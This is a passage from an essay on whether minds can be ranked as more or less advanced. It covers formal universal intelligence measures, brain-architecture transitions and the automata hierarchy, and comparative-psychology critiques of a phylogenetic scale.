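One could object that these machines are contrived, since nobody would adopt the chess machine except to make Hibbard's point. Perhaps all the machines that a sensible person would use give roughly the same rankings. That would be enough for most purposes, but no one has yet defined "sensible". Leike and Hutter recount an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how likely each machine is to imitate each other one, given the lengths of the translators. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines and found that none exists. One could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard machine.

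The alternative is to pick a simple machine and examine the results. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, then generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so they count for more without anyone having to calculate $K$. They discarded programs that ran too long. Rewards lay between −100 and 100, and each program ran twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

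Legg and Veness tested several learning programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest mostly repeats whichever action has produced the highest average reward, ignoring everything it observes. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, is a workable approximation to AIXI. Every learner except MC-AIXI, which was slow to run, was run against 10,000 sampled programs in each test. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the scores followed the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols the machine uses or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation in its output.

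This result is encouraging, but Legg and Veness call it a single data point, from the first and only machine they tried. The variations they tested were also close relatives of that machine. And the agents made the task fairly easy, because some were more general versions of others. An agent that can do everything another can, and more, should score higher on almost any machine. The difficult cases are pairs with opposite strengths, like A and B in the toy example, or the bee and the monkey. Legg and Veness expect a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, to favour environments made of lists, and one resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules, to favour logical environments. Running two specialised agents on both machines would be informative.

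Their results also depended on the length of the trials. When they shortened the trials, MC-AIXI lost its place in the ranking because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Some people prefer quick learning and others prefer what slow learning eventually makes possible, so they disagree about how long a learner should have before it is judged.

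### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics think that the No Free Lunch theorem, the starting point of Chollet's argument, rules out any universal measure because it implies that all learners perform equally well on average. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly as a point of logic, that the theorem assumes all problems have equal weight, whereas their measure gives simple environments more weight.

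Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents, which makes it easier to see what the answer commits them to. In a simple case, an agent chooses between left and right twice and receives a reward of 0 or 1 each time. Every possible way of assigning the rewards counts equally. If the agent goes left and gets 1, half of the assignments that fit this experience reward going left the next time and half don't. The same is true of going right. The agent can therefore expect 0.5 in the second round whatever it does. Because its experience doesn't help it choose, even a brilliant learner has the same expected reward as an agent that chooses at random.

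Hibbard's proof covers environments that never return to exactly the same state. He argues that our universe is one of these because, under the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always happening somewhere. We can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. An animal that has found nectar in one yellow flower has some reason to try another, even though no two flowers are identical. Our world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems, so defenders of formal measures can fairly say that the objection fails.

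But then the ranking rests on an assumption about which problems deserve weight, and simplicity isn't the only possible basis for it. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor favors short programs as explanations of what one has seen, whereas the intelligence measure uses programs as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue that they should count for more. (With infinitely many environments the weights must still shrink towards zero eventually, which is one reason he prefers a finite set.) He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, with upper and lower limits on length, so that they resemble the physical world more closely. Legg and Veness similarly say that a complex reference machine should probably mirror the real world, because that is where we want our agents to be effective.

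A standard tied to the physical world would be less parochial than one tied to people, since bees and monkeys live in the same world, though in very different parts of it. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's driving system would drive far better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. The young honeybee's homing is more like Google's system. She does very well if we weight environments by how often honeybees meet them, but nobody knows how she would do if we weighted them by program length.

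### Tests for any kind of subject

A definition that no one can calculate can't be used to compare actual subjects, and some researchers have tried to turn the idea into tests. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test meant to work for any biological or artificial system, however slow or fast. The test adjusts its difficulty to the subject's results, and the examiner can stop it at any time and get an approximate score. It gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do, and includes only environments that respond at once and help to distinguish one subject from another. The wider project is called universal psychometrics, which *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) defines as the evaluation of the cognitive abilities of any kind of subject.

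The C-test, a forerunner of this work, shows that a formal measure can rate the difficulty of test items without human scores. Its items are letter sequences like those in ordinary intelligence tests. One runs a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one runs a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two sequences alternate. In an ordinary test, an item is considered hard if many people get it wrong. In the C-test, difficulty is calculated using a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, which gives 9 for the first item and 12 for the second. However, the letters still suit people who know the alphabet.

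To address the problem with letters, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, propose keeping the abstract task the same and changing the interface for each subject. A pattern could appear as shapes on a screen for a person and as a string of characters for a program. The score is the best result the subject achieves under any combination of timing and resolution. This is close to a formal version of the idea that a capacity is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Timing alone can make a large difference. They mention the chimpanzee Ayumu, who could note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. Plants, if they have cognitive abilities at all, would need far longer than any animal.

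No examiner can try every interface, so the best result found may fall short of the best result possible. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that universal tests will tend to underestimate their subjects. The error is unlikely to be the same for every subject, because we know far more about presenting tasks to people than to octopuses. Human limitations can therefore affect the search for an interface even when the task itself is neutral. Rewards raise the same difficulty, since a formal agent wants reward by definition, but an examiner has to find out what an animal wants before she can offer it. In the hardest case they consider, the examiner doesn't know which thing in the environment is the agent. A long search also risks overestimating the subject, which may learn during the search, so that the examiner measures the effects of her own training. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a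 test for every possible agent in the physical world, in a reasonable amount of time, is "just a theoretical idea".

Researchers tried an early version on people and on simple learning programs, using the same exercises but a different interface for each group. The people did no better than basic Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the exercises' simple random structure suited the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list several possible explanations, including overly simple patterns and the absence of social behaviour, and conclude from the result that the prototype doesn't measure intelligence properly.

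The researchers are probably right, but they rejected the prototype because humans didn't come out clearly ahead, which is awkward for anyone who wants to replace the human standard. Carnap would have allowed this, since he thought a new concept should resemble the old one in most cases. But unlike the thermometer, the prototype had no successful laws to support it, so the researchers had little reason to trust the test when it disagreed with common sense.

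### Predicting and benefiting

The most recent proposal drops the sum over all environments. Chen compares six existing definitions of intelligence, based on IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. He finds that prediction explains a good deal and is well suited to experiments, but that it leaves out how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. He therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. A program that forecast every storm but couldn't act on its forecasts would have only the ability to predict. Chen considers this the most satisfactory definition for comparing humans with AI.

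To test the first part, someone has to decide what the subject should predict, even though neither part mentions humans and both seem to apply to a bee as easily as to a chatbot. Legg and Hutter discuss a suggestion to test machines by how far they can compress text, which in effect tests how well they predict the next character. At that time the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people needed about 1. They note that a young child knows a lot about how to act in the world, but little of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. A dog might predict a sequence of smells better than any of us. One could include every possible sequence and weight the simple ones more heavily, but the weights would again depend on the choice of reference machine. The guarantee that Leike and Hutter cite for prediction doesn't solve the problem, because it limits the errors of an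 ideal predictor and provides no way to rank two ordinary ones with different strengths.

The second part requires a decision about what counts as a benefit. For animals, the benefits could be food, survival and offspring, though Legg and Hutter joke that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A chatbot doesn't eat or reproduce, so its developers or users have to decide what counts. If one user wants accurate answers and another wants entertaining ones, they could rank the same two chatbots in opposite orders, even if both predict equally well.

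## The view that advancement lies in how a mind is organised

A formal measure scores a mind by its results on many tasks, so somebody has to decide how much each task counts. We might avoid that decision by looking at how a mind is built. A house can't have a third storey without a second, so we can order houses by their storeys without asking what each house is good for or how closely it resembles our own. Several biologists and philosophers think minds have something like storeys, with later kinds of organisation depending on earlier ones.

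### Morgan's higher and lower faculties

In 1894 the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, laid down a rule that psychologists now call Morgan's Canon. Under this rule, we should never explain an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower in the psychological scale would explain it too. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident with his head and eventually learned to repeat the success. Learning from a lucky accident explains the behaviour, so under the Canon we shouldn't credit the dog with understanding latches. Morgan made an exception for animals that we know, from independent evidence, to have the higher faculty.

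Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, argues that many psychologists misrepresent Morgan by reading the Canon as advice to prefer simple explanations. Morgan conceded that it may be simpler to say that an animal reasons than to trace its behaviour to a complicated history of experience. He remarked that it would also be simpler to suppose that a sudden rift opened the canyon of the Colorado than that the river slowly wore it away. Because the Canon relies on an order of faculties, Morgan had to explain what makes one faculty higher than another.

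Morgan's explanation was that higher faculties evolved from "lower precursors", so an animal may have the precursor without the higher faculty. Philosophers have generally considered his argument for the Canon fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. On their reading, Morgan assumed that any organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

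The first assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose that 90 out of 100 species can learn by trial and error, and that 60 of those 90 can also reason. Every species that reasons also learns by trial and error, as Morgan assumed, yet a species picked at random from the 90 is more likely to reason than not. The assumption about advantage helps here. If trial and error is enough to open gates, reasoning brings no new advantage at gates, so seeing a dog open one gives us no grounds for thinking that reasoning evolved in dogs.

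Morgan's first assumption also suggests a meaning for "higher" that doesn't refer to humans. One faculty is higher than another if everything that has the first also has the second, but some things have the second without the first. We can call this an order by inclusion, because the creatures with the higher faculty form a smaller group within the group that has the lower one. If biologists found a species that could reason but couldn't learn by trial and error, reasoning would not be higher than trial and error in this sense. They would have to define the two faculties separately, because if "reasoning" meant trial and error plus something else, no discovery could disprove the order.

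An animal with higher faculties need not be better at everything. Morgan considered three ways a dog's faculties might compare with a person's. The dog might match us in the lowest faculty, fall somewhat short in the next and lack the highest. It might have all our faculties, each reduced in the same proportion. Or each faculty might vary separately, with the dog surpassing us in the lowest and falling short in the others by different amounts. Morgan thought the last most likely, because natural selection develops whatever helps an animal in its own conditions of life.

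The human mind still influenced which faculties Morgan put on the scale. He held that we know only our own minds directly and must interpret all others in terms of them. He compared the psychologist to a spring-driven chronometer trying to understand a kitchen clock, which would never think of weights and a pendulum. Insect nervous systems seemed to him so unlike ours that he restricted his book to the higher vertebrates. He concluded that there was too little evidence that any animal can reason or perceive relations between things. Honeybees, which he had excluded along with other insects, can learn to choose whichever item is the same as a sample, and this is now good evidence that they perceive relations.

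### Stages of learning

Later writers replaced Morgan's faculties with particular ways of learning. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures can also learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures also have an internal model of the world, in which they can try out an action before risking it. Gregorian creatures add language and models of their social world. If a berry makes animals ill, a Darwinian species comes to avoid it only as the animals that eat it leave fewer offspring, while a Skinnerian animal avoids it after one bad meal. A Popperian animal may foresee that the berry will make it ill, and a Gregorian one can be warned by others.

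The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose five transitions. The first was learning using neurons. The second was simple associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus or an action with an outcome. The third was "unlimited" associative learning, which extends to new combinations of stimuli and actions and lets the animal build on what it has learned. The fourth was imagination, and the fifth was symbolic thought. They argue that unlimited associative learning made conscious experience possible.

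Dennett's scheme orders creatures by inclusion, since each kind keeps the abilities of the kinds below it. Machines can break this order. Deep Blue, the chess computer, looked ahead through possible moves, much as a Popperian creature would, but it didn't learn from reward as a Skinnerian creature does. Engineers can leave out the lower abilities because, unlike evolution, they don't have to build on what is already there. The order may therefore hold only for evolved minds, although its definition doesn't restrict it to them.

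### Five kinds of nervous system

Barron and colleagues classify nervous systems by their computational architecture. They focus particularly on control flow, the route information takes from the senses to the muscles, including anything that can redirect it on the way. They think at least five major transitions have occurred in animals, each producing a new type of architecture.

The first type is decentralised. The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a net of neurons but no brain, and signals pass locally between sensory cells and the cells that move the body. Its net contains three separate networks. One makes the body narrower, another pulls it into a ball, and the third stretches it in response to light. Animals with such nets can habituate, meaning they stop responding to a harmless stimulus after many repetitions. Habituation doesn't require neurons, since the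 single-celled *Stentor* can do it too. Animals with nerve nets can also become more sensitive to a stimulus, and researchers have reported simple associative learning in sea anemones.

Flatworms and nematodes have a centralised architecture, with a brain in the head, close to the main sense organs. Information flows mostly in one direction, from the senses through the brain to the body. Because signals from several senses reach the same place, a worm can learn about combinations of signals. Worms also show an effect called blocking. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that always appears alongside the first.

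Insect brains are recurrent, meaning that later stages feed their output back into earlier ones. In a fruit fly's brain, information circulates through loops that connect the major systems. A signal can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone, which provides a working memory and lets the insect relate events separated in time. A honeybee needs something like this memory to compare an item with a sample she saw a moment ago. Feedback also lets an insect's brain use a copy of its motor commands to cancel out the apparent motion that the insect's movements cause.

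Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as the octopus, have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated architecture, in which several recurrent systems work in parallel and influence one another. When a mammal acts, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, control of a movement shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum, so learning changes the route that information takes. Parallel loops also let an animal model the consequences of an action over both short and long periods. A bird's brain probably has an equivalent architecture made of clusters of neurons rather than layers.

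The last type is reflective, and humans are the only animal example Barron and colleagues give. In computing, reflection is a program's ability to inspect and change its own code. They suggest that the human brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit the task. For example, someone who keeps losing her place in a long calculation can decide to check each step aloud before starting the next. Language makes this easier, because one person's instructions can reorganise how another person works. Ordinary computers can also modify their own programs, though programmers rarely make them do so.

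### Why structure rather than capacities

Most other accounts of major transitions focus on new capacities, such as imagination or language. Barron and colleagues object that there is no agreed list of which capacities are basic and which derive from others. Without one, researchers tend to pick the changes that impress them, especially those that make humans unusual. New capacities are also hard to explain as transitions. If language helped the first speakers straight away, ordinary natural selection explains it without appeal to a major transition. If it helped only their descendants, its first appearance is left unexplained, because natural selection can't favour a trait for benefits that come later.

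A change in wiring can be useful immediately if it saves resources. A human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. Suppose an animal has to combine information from ten sense organs. Connecting every pair takes 45 links, while connecting each organ to a central ganglion takes ten. An eleventh organ would require ten more links in the first design and only one in the second. Recurrence saves neurons by using the same ones for several rounds of processing, where a one-way brain would need extra layers. The first animals with the new wiring may have had no new abilities, but their descendants could evolve abilities that the old wiring did not allow.

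Structure can also provide evidence where there is little behaviour to observe. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (2024) applies the five types to organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory. An organoid's pattern of connections might indicate what kinds of processing it could support, even though it can't perform a behavioural test such as running a maze.

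### "Cumulative but not progressive"

Barron and colleagues describe their transitions as "cumulative but not progressive". Each architecture depends on earlier ones. Feedback loops, for instance, become powerful only in a brain that already brings information together. But the later architecture isn't better than the earlier one. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. A central brain is a bottleneck that a diffuse net doesn't have, and recurrent networks need more training before they become useful. The honeybee already finds her way home after a few short flights, and great mental flexibility would be of little use to such a small, short-lived animal.

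Yet Barron and colleagues also call the centralised system of worms a "more advanced computational architecture". This is consistent if "more advanced" means only that one architecture builds on another, as an advanced algebra course builds on an elementary one without being better for every student. In this sense the monkey is more advanced than the bee, even if the bee learns faster, because laminated architecture builds on recurrent architecture.

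So the view gives "more advanced" a definite meaning, but one that leaves out much of what people want to learn from the phrase. Barron and colleagues say that animals on either side of a transition may have similar capacities and differ mainly in what their descendants could evolve. It would be odd to call an animal's mind more advanced because of what its remote descendants might do.

The scale is also coarse. Most people would say that a chimpanzee's mind is more advanced than a frog's, but both animals have laminated brains, so the five types don't separate them. Barron and colleagues add that lamination is particularly developed in mammals and that a larger prefrontal cortex expands parallel processing. That might put the chimpanzee ahead, but only by the amount of lamination, which we would then need a way to measure. Carnap would probably have said that the new concept is more exact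 than the everyday one but not very similar to it. Whether it is worth adopting in place of the everyday one would depend on how many general laws it lets us state.

### Machines with better memories

Barron and colleagues describe their architectures in words, which leaves room for argument about borderline brains. Klein and Barron (2024), in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, turn to mathematics for a more exact description. The hierarchy of formal automata classifies idealised machines by the patterns they can recognise. A "language", in this field, is any set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises a language if it can tell which strings belong to it. Three of the levels are enough to show how the hierarchy works:

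- A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can recognise the strings that contain an even number of a's, by switching between one state for "even so far" and another for "odd so far".
- A pushdown automaton also has a stack, which Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, compare to a stack of cafeteria trays, because the machine can take only the top item. It can recognise strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb, by adding a tray for each a and removing one for each b.
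- A Turing machine has an unlimited tape that it can read and write anywhere. It can recognise strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, such as aabbcc, by going back and forth and crossing off one of each. A pushdown automaton can't, because matching the b's against the a's uses up the stack and leaves nothing to match the c's against.

To see why a finite-state machine fails on the second language, suppose it has five states. At least two of the six strings from a to aaaaaa must then leave it in the same state. If those are aaa and aaaaa, the machine can't distinguish aaabbb from aaaaabbb, though only the first belongs to the language. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

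This is an order by inclusion that mathematicians can prove. Every Turing machine contains a finite-state machine, as Fitch and Friederici point out, so it can recognise everything that a finite-state machine can. Legg and Hutter had to weight environments because an agent that does better in one may do worse in another, but nobody needs to weight languages here, because the more powerful machine can recognise every language that the weaker one can.

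Klein and Barron model a cognitive transition by where a system's effective architecture falls on this hierarchy. They connect wiring to levels using earlier work that relates types of artificial neural network to types of automaton. The levels don't correspond one to one with the five architectures. According to the newsletter *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, Klein and Barron place nerve nets and central brains on the same level, so the hydra and the flatworm are both finite-state systems.

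### A test with artificial networks

If architecture matters in the way Barron and colleagues propose, changing a network's wiring should change what it can learn, even when its size stays the same. Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial neural networks in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*. A feed-forward network read a whole string of letters at once. A recurrent network could read the string through a window that moved one letter at a time, carrying information between steps in its internal state. Some recurrent networks also had gates, which control how much of the earlier state is kept at each step and make training more stable. To imitate lamination, Voudouris and colleagues split the middle layers of some networks into two channels that rejoined at the end.

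The networks had between 32 and 512 neurons, in one to three layers. Each had to learn to tell whether a string of letters followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may occur where. Each grammar had 500 correct and 500 incorrect strings, all twelve letters long and drawn from a six-letter alphabet. Voudouris and colleagues trained the networks on most of the strings, tested them on the rest, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of architecture from those of size and depth. The table gives the model's estimates of how many test strings the networks classified correctly, ordered from the simplest type of grammar to the most complex.

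| What makes a string correct | Feed-forward | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| It contains only permitted short sequences | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| It also contains certain required sequences | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Each required sequence occurs only once | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| The required sequences also come in a set order | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| A sequence repeats a multiple of two (or three) times | 86.8% | 89.6% |
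| Its two halves fit together | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Its three thirds fit together | 92.8% | 96.5% |

Gated recurrent networks did better than feed-forward networks on every type, with the largest gains on the last three. On the most complex type, they made about half as many errors. But recurrent networks without gates did worse than feed-forward ones on most types. Voudouris and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and compare the difficulty to the barrier that a lineage must cross in a major transition. The result also suggests that feedback loops are of limited use without something to regulate them.

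The experiment doesn't show that recurrence moved the networks to a higher level of the hierarchy. A finite-state machine with enough states can apply any rule to strings of a single fixed length. In some of the languages with two matching halves, for example, the first letter determines which letters may come seventh, the second determines the eighth, and so on. A network with a seven-letter window can check each pair without a stack, and that window size gave the highest average score for this type of grammar. Voudouris and colleagues studied what networks of a given size can learn in a limited time, and their evidence for gated recurrence is good on that question.

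Lamination brought no such gain. It changed the estimated score by less than a tenth of a percentage point in feed-forward and gated networks, and lowered it by 0.9 points in recurrent networks without gates. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that parallel channels may need extra mechanisms to coordinate them, or may help only with other tasks, such as learning songs or making tools. They could well be right, since the two channels in these networks meet only at the end, while the parallel systems in a vertebrate brain interact throughout. Still, on this view the monkey ranks above the bee because of lamination, and the experiment provides no evidence that lamination makes a mind more capable.

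### Which transitions count

Barron and colleagues warn that major transitions shouldn't simply be the changes that strike us as important. Yet their series ends with an architecture for which humans are the only animal example, and they acknowledge that many structural changes might qualify and that these five are the ones they consider especially important. A biologist who cared most about insects might find just as many important divisions among insect brains. Barron and colleagues can fairly reply that control flow is a fact about a brain's wiring, which anyone can check whatever prompted the research. However, the choice of divisions determines which animals rank equally, and we can't determine from the wiring alone how large a difference must be to count as major.

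Other researchers have proposed different lists. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero", in which unspecialised cells began to coordinate their behaviour before there were any neurons. Specialised cells such as neurons later took over this coordination, and then formed tissues and organs. These later stages correspond to the decentralised and centralised architectures of Barron and colleagues, and the addition doesn't change the order of those architectures.

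Ginsburg and Jablonka's list is harder to reconcile with Barron and colleagues' list, because it classifies ways of learning. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, thinks the two lists roughly match and complement each other. Barron and colleagues say there is "no easy mapping" between their transitions and those of other accounts, because the transitions are different in kind. If two groups used different criteria and still divided animals in the same places, that would be some evidence that the divisions exist in nature. A loose match is weaker evidence, since any two lists that begin with the simplest animals and end with human symbols are bound to look somewhat alike.

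Barron and colleagues took the idea of major transitions from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who in 1995 listed eight in the history of life. According to Saberi, critics called the list arbitrary because it mixes transitions in which separate units joined to form a larger one, such as the origin of multicellular organisms, with transitions that brought a new way of passing on information, such as the origin of language. This criticism applies less to Barron and colleagues because they use one criterion, control flow, throughout.

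### Power that doesn't show in behaviour

The mathematical hierarchy avoids disputes about where to draw the lines, but it is hard to apply to real brains. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, and no brain or computer does. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* (2026) notes that we can also describe every digital computer as a finite-state machine. If we applied the definitions strictly, all brains and laptops would be on the lowest level. Klein and Barron use the word "effective" to allow some idealisation. This is reasonable for a laptop, because we understand it much better as a Turing machine that might run out of memory than as an enormous list of states.

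With a brain, it is less clear which limits to ignore. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", in which one clause sits inside another. Keeping track of such clauses at any depth requires something like a stack, but people get lost after about three levels of nesting. Perhaps we have a very small stack, or perhaps we have none and use methods that work for short sentences. Our behaviour fits both descriptions, but they put us at different levels of the classification.

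The hierarchy may also fail to separate other animals from one another. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* (2024) discusses the biologist Tecumseh Fitch's hypothesis that non-human organisms find it difficult or impossible to process patterns beyond the finite-state level. Some researchers think certain birdsongs are counterexamples, but others doubt it. If Fitch is right, the hierarchy puts humans above every other species but can't rank monkeys above bees.

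An animal with a powerful brain may have little use for its power. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down* reports a preliminary analysis in which the action sequences in mouse grooming were less complex than finch vocalisations. Mice and finches both have laminated brains. A mouse gains nothing by grooming itself in a more elaborate pattern, so its grooming reveals little about its capacity. To find out more, researchers would have to set mice and finches the same problems.

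In the networks that Voudouris and colleagues tested, gated recurrence helped most with the most complex grammars. They think that simple grammars capture much of the complexity of natural stimuli, so a small animal with a short life may never face a problem that makes a more complex brain worth having. They suggest this is probably why simple nervous systems still vastly outnumber complex ones.

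## The view that minds differ without being higher or lower

The lineages of today's nematodes and jellyfish have been evolving for as long as ours. Many comparative psychologists conclude that these animals are not relics of an earlier stage, and that the minds of living species can differ without any being higher or lower.

### A tree instead of a scale

In the mid-twentieth century, leading psychologists still placed animals on a scale. Marino (2024) quotes Harry Harlow, who suggested in 1958 that animals' abilities on learning tasks "would correspond roughly to their positions on the phylogenetic scale". Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes how M. E. Bitterman then compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one task, an animal learned which of two options brought a reward, and Bitterman kept switching the reward from one to the other.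 Rats adjusted faster as the switches went on, but his goldfish did not, though he later withdrew the claim that goldfish never do. He classed each species' results as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones, so he inferred that new ways of adjusting appear earlier in spatial problems "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

Hodos and Campbell objected in 1969 that there is no such scale. Evolution has produced a branching tree, and all living species are at the tips of its branches. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and monkeys did not descend from rats. The goldfish's line and the rat's line have had the same amount of time to change since their last common ancestor.

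A comparison of living species can't reveal a trend by itself. Suppose rats adjust faster each time the rewarded choice is switched, and goldfish don't. The rat's ancestors may have gained this ability after the two lines split, or the common ancestor may have had it and the goldfish's line lost it. Adding monkeys and humans doesn't help, because they are on the rat's side of the split. Testing sharks would be more useful, because their line branched off earlier. If sharks also improved, a loss in goldfish would become more likely.

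The series fish, rat, monkey, human looks like progress partly because it is ordered by how closely each animal is related to humans. Ordering animals by how closely they are related to goldfish gives human, sturgeon, salmon, carp, goldfish. If some ability increased along that series, few people would conclude that evolution had been progressing toward the goldfish.

Macphail accepts the objection but argues that Bitterman's choice of species is useful for testing a different claim. Many psychologists of the time assumed that all animals learn in the same way. A difference between any two species would refute that assumption, and distantly related species with different ways of life are the most likely to differ.

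### Ranks without ancestry

Defenders of ranking answered that a rank need not be a stage in a species' ancestry. Biologists distinguish a clade, which is a branch of the evolutionary tree, from a grade, which is a level of organisation that separate branches can reach independently. The laminated brains that Barron and colleagues attribute to both vertebrates and octopuses would be a grade. Gilbert Gottlieb argued in 1984 that comparative psychology did have a theory, which classified behaviour by grades. He and others used "anagenesis" to mean progress from one grade to the next.

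Hodos and Campbell returned to the subject in 1990 and 1991. Greenberg (1995) reports their reply in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* and tries to answer it. They objected that evolutionary scientists don't agree on what anagenesis means, and that evolutionary progress is hard to define satisfactorily. Some psychologists preferred the term "integrative levels", meaning levels of increasing organisation and complexity, but Hodos and Campbell saw no essential difference between these and anagenesis.

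Greenberg identifies progress with growing complexity, which some biologists measure by the number of different kinds of parts in an organism. For behaviour, he turns to the psychologist T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by plasticity, roughly how far their behaviour can change. He also points out that comparing distant relatives can be useful. For example, toxicity tests on rodents can indicate how people will react to a substance.

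The toxicity tests don't support a ranking, because a rat can be a good stand-in for a person without being lower than one. Plasticity is a better basis for ranking, since one could measure it without assuming anything about descent. But Greenberg's own use of the levels reintroduces a human standard. Schneirla's scheme had put all primates on the top level, and Greenberg divides that level into primates that don't use language, apes that do, and humans. An ape that has learned to communicate with symbols would then be a level above an untrained sister with the same brain. Greenberg also concedes that the criteria for grades are subjective.

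According to Macphail, calling one species "more advanced" than another would be justified if some constraint made intelligence evolve in the same order in every lineage, with each new mechanism depending on all the earlier ones. A species with more of these mechanisms would then be further along a path that every lineage has to take. If lineages have taken different paths, assigning two species to different grades of intelligence tells us little.

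### Abilities fitted to a way of life

Ecology gives a reason to expect different paths because, as Morgan saw, natural selection fits an animal's faculties to its niche, and niches pose different problems. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, conclude that there is not "one cognition" that some species have more of than others.

Dogs are outstanding at communicating with people, but wolves outperform them at using physical cues to find hidden food, and dogs cooperate poorly with one another. Bräuer and colleagues infer that domestication favoured cooperation with humans rather than general social skill. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools from leaves, but they don't seem to understand how a partner contributes to a shared task. They also do worse than ravens and keas in most puzzles that involve pulling food up on a string.

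Pigeons beat people at a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about probability. In the original puzzle, a player chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door, always one without the prize, and offers the player the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three. In an experiment, pigeons came to switch on nearly every trial, while people tended to match their choices to the odds. Someone who switches on two thirds of the trials wins only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who always switches. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people were looking for a rule that would win every time, a habit that makes them win less often here but would help in a game with a hidden pattern.

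These cases refute the idea that a clever species is clever at everything. They can't show how often abilities go together, because Bräuer and colleagues chose them to illustrate a point. The researchers also mention contrary evidence that New Caledonian crows outperformed carrion crows on physical problems that didn't involve tools, so skill with tools may bring wider benefits. They claim only that abilities need not cluster in other species as they do in humans.

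### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among the non-human ones, which left no demonstrated basis for ranking them by it. He defined intelligence as a general capacity to solve problems. A songbird can learn songs and a pigeon can't, but he didn't count this as a difference in intelligence if the two birds did equally well on everything else. Species could therefore have the specialised skills that Bräuer and colleagues describe and still be equal in Macphail's sense.

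His main argument is that when one species solves a problem and another fails, the cause may be what he and Bitterman called contextual variables, such as hunger, eyesight and the appeal of the reward, rather than intelligence. Rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down abruptly when the reward dropped to 16, and became slower than rats that had received 16 all along. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 didn't slow down at all. Bitterman took this to mean that rats form expectations and can be disappointed, while fish only link stimuli to responses. But he later found that goldfish learned to associate a colour and a line they had seen together, a kind of link he had thought they couldn't form. And when the reward is sugar water, rats don't slow down in the same way after a switch to a weaker solution.

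*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a similar case. For years pigeons seemed unable to learn the general rule "choose the one that matches the sample", and apparently memorised particular displays instead. Experimenters then made the birds peck the sample 20 times before the options appeared, and trained them with three stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli produce only four possible displays, which a bird can memorise, while three produce twelve. After this training, pigeons applied the rule to new stimuli as well as monkeys did.

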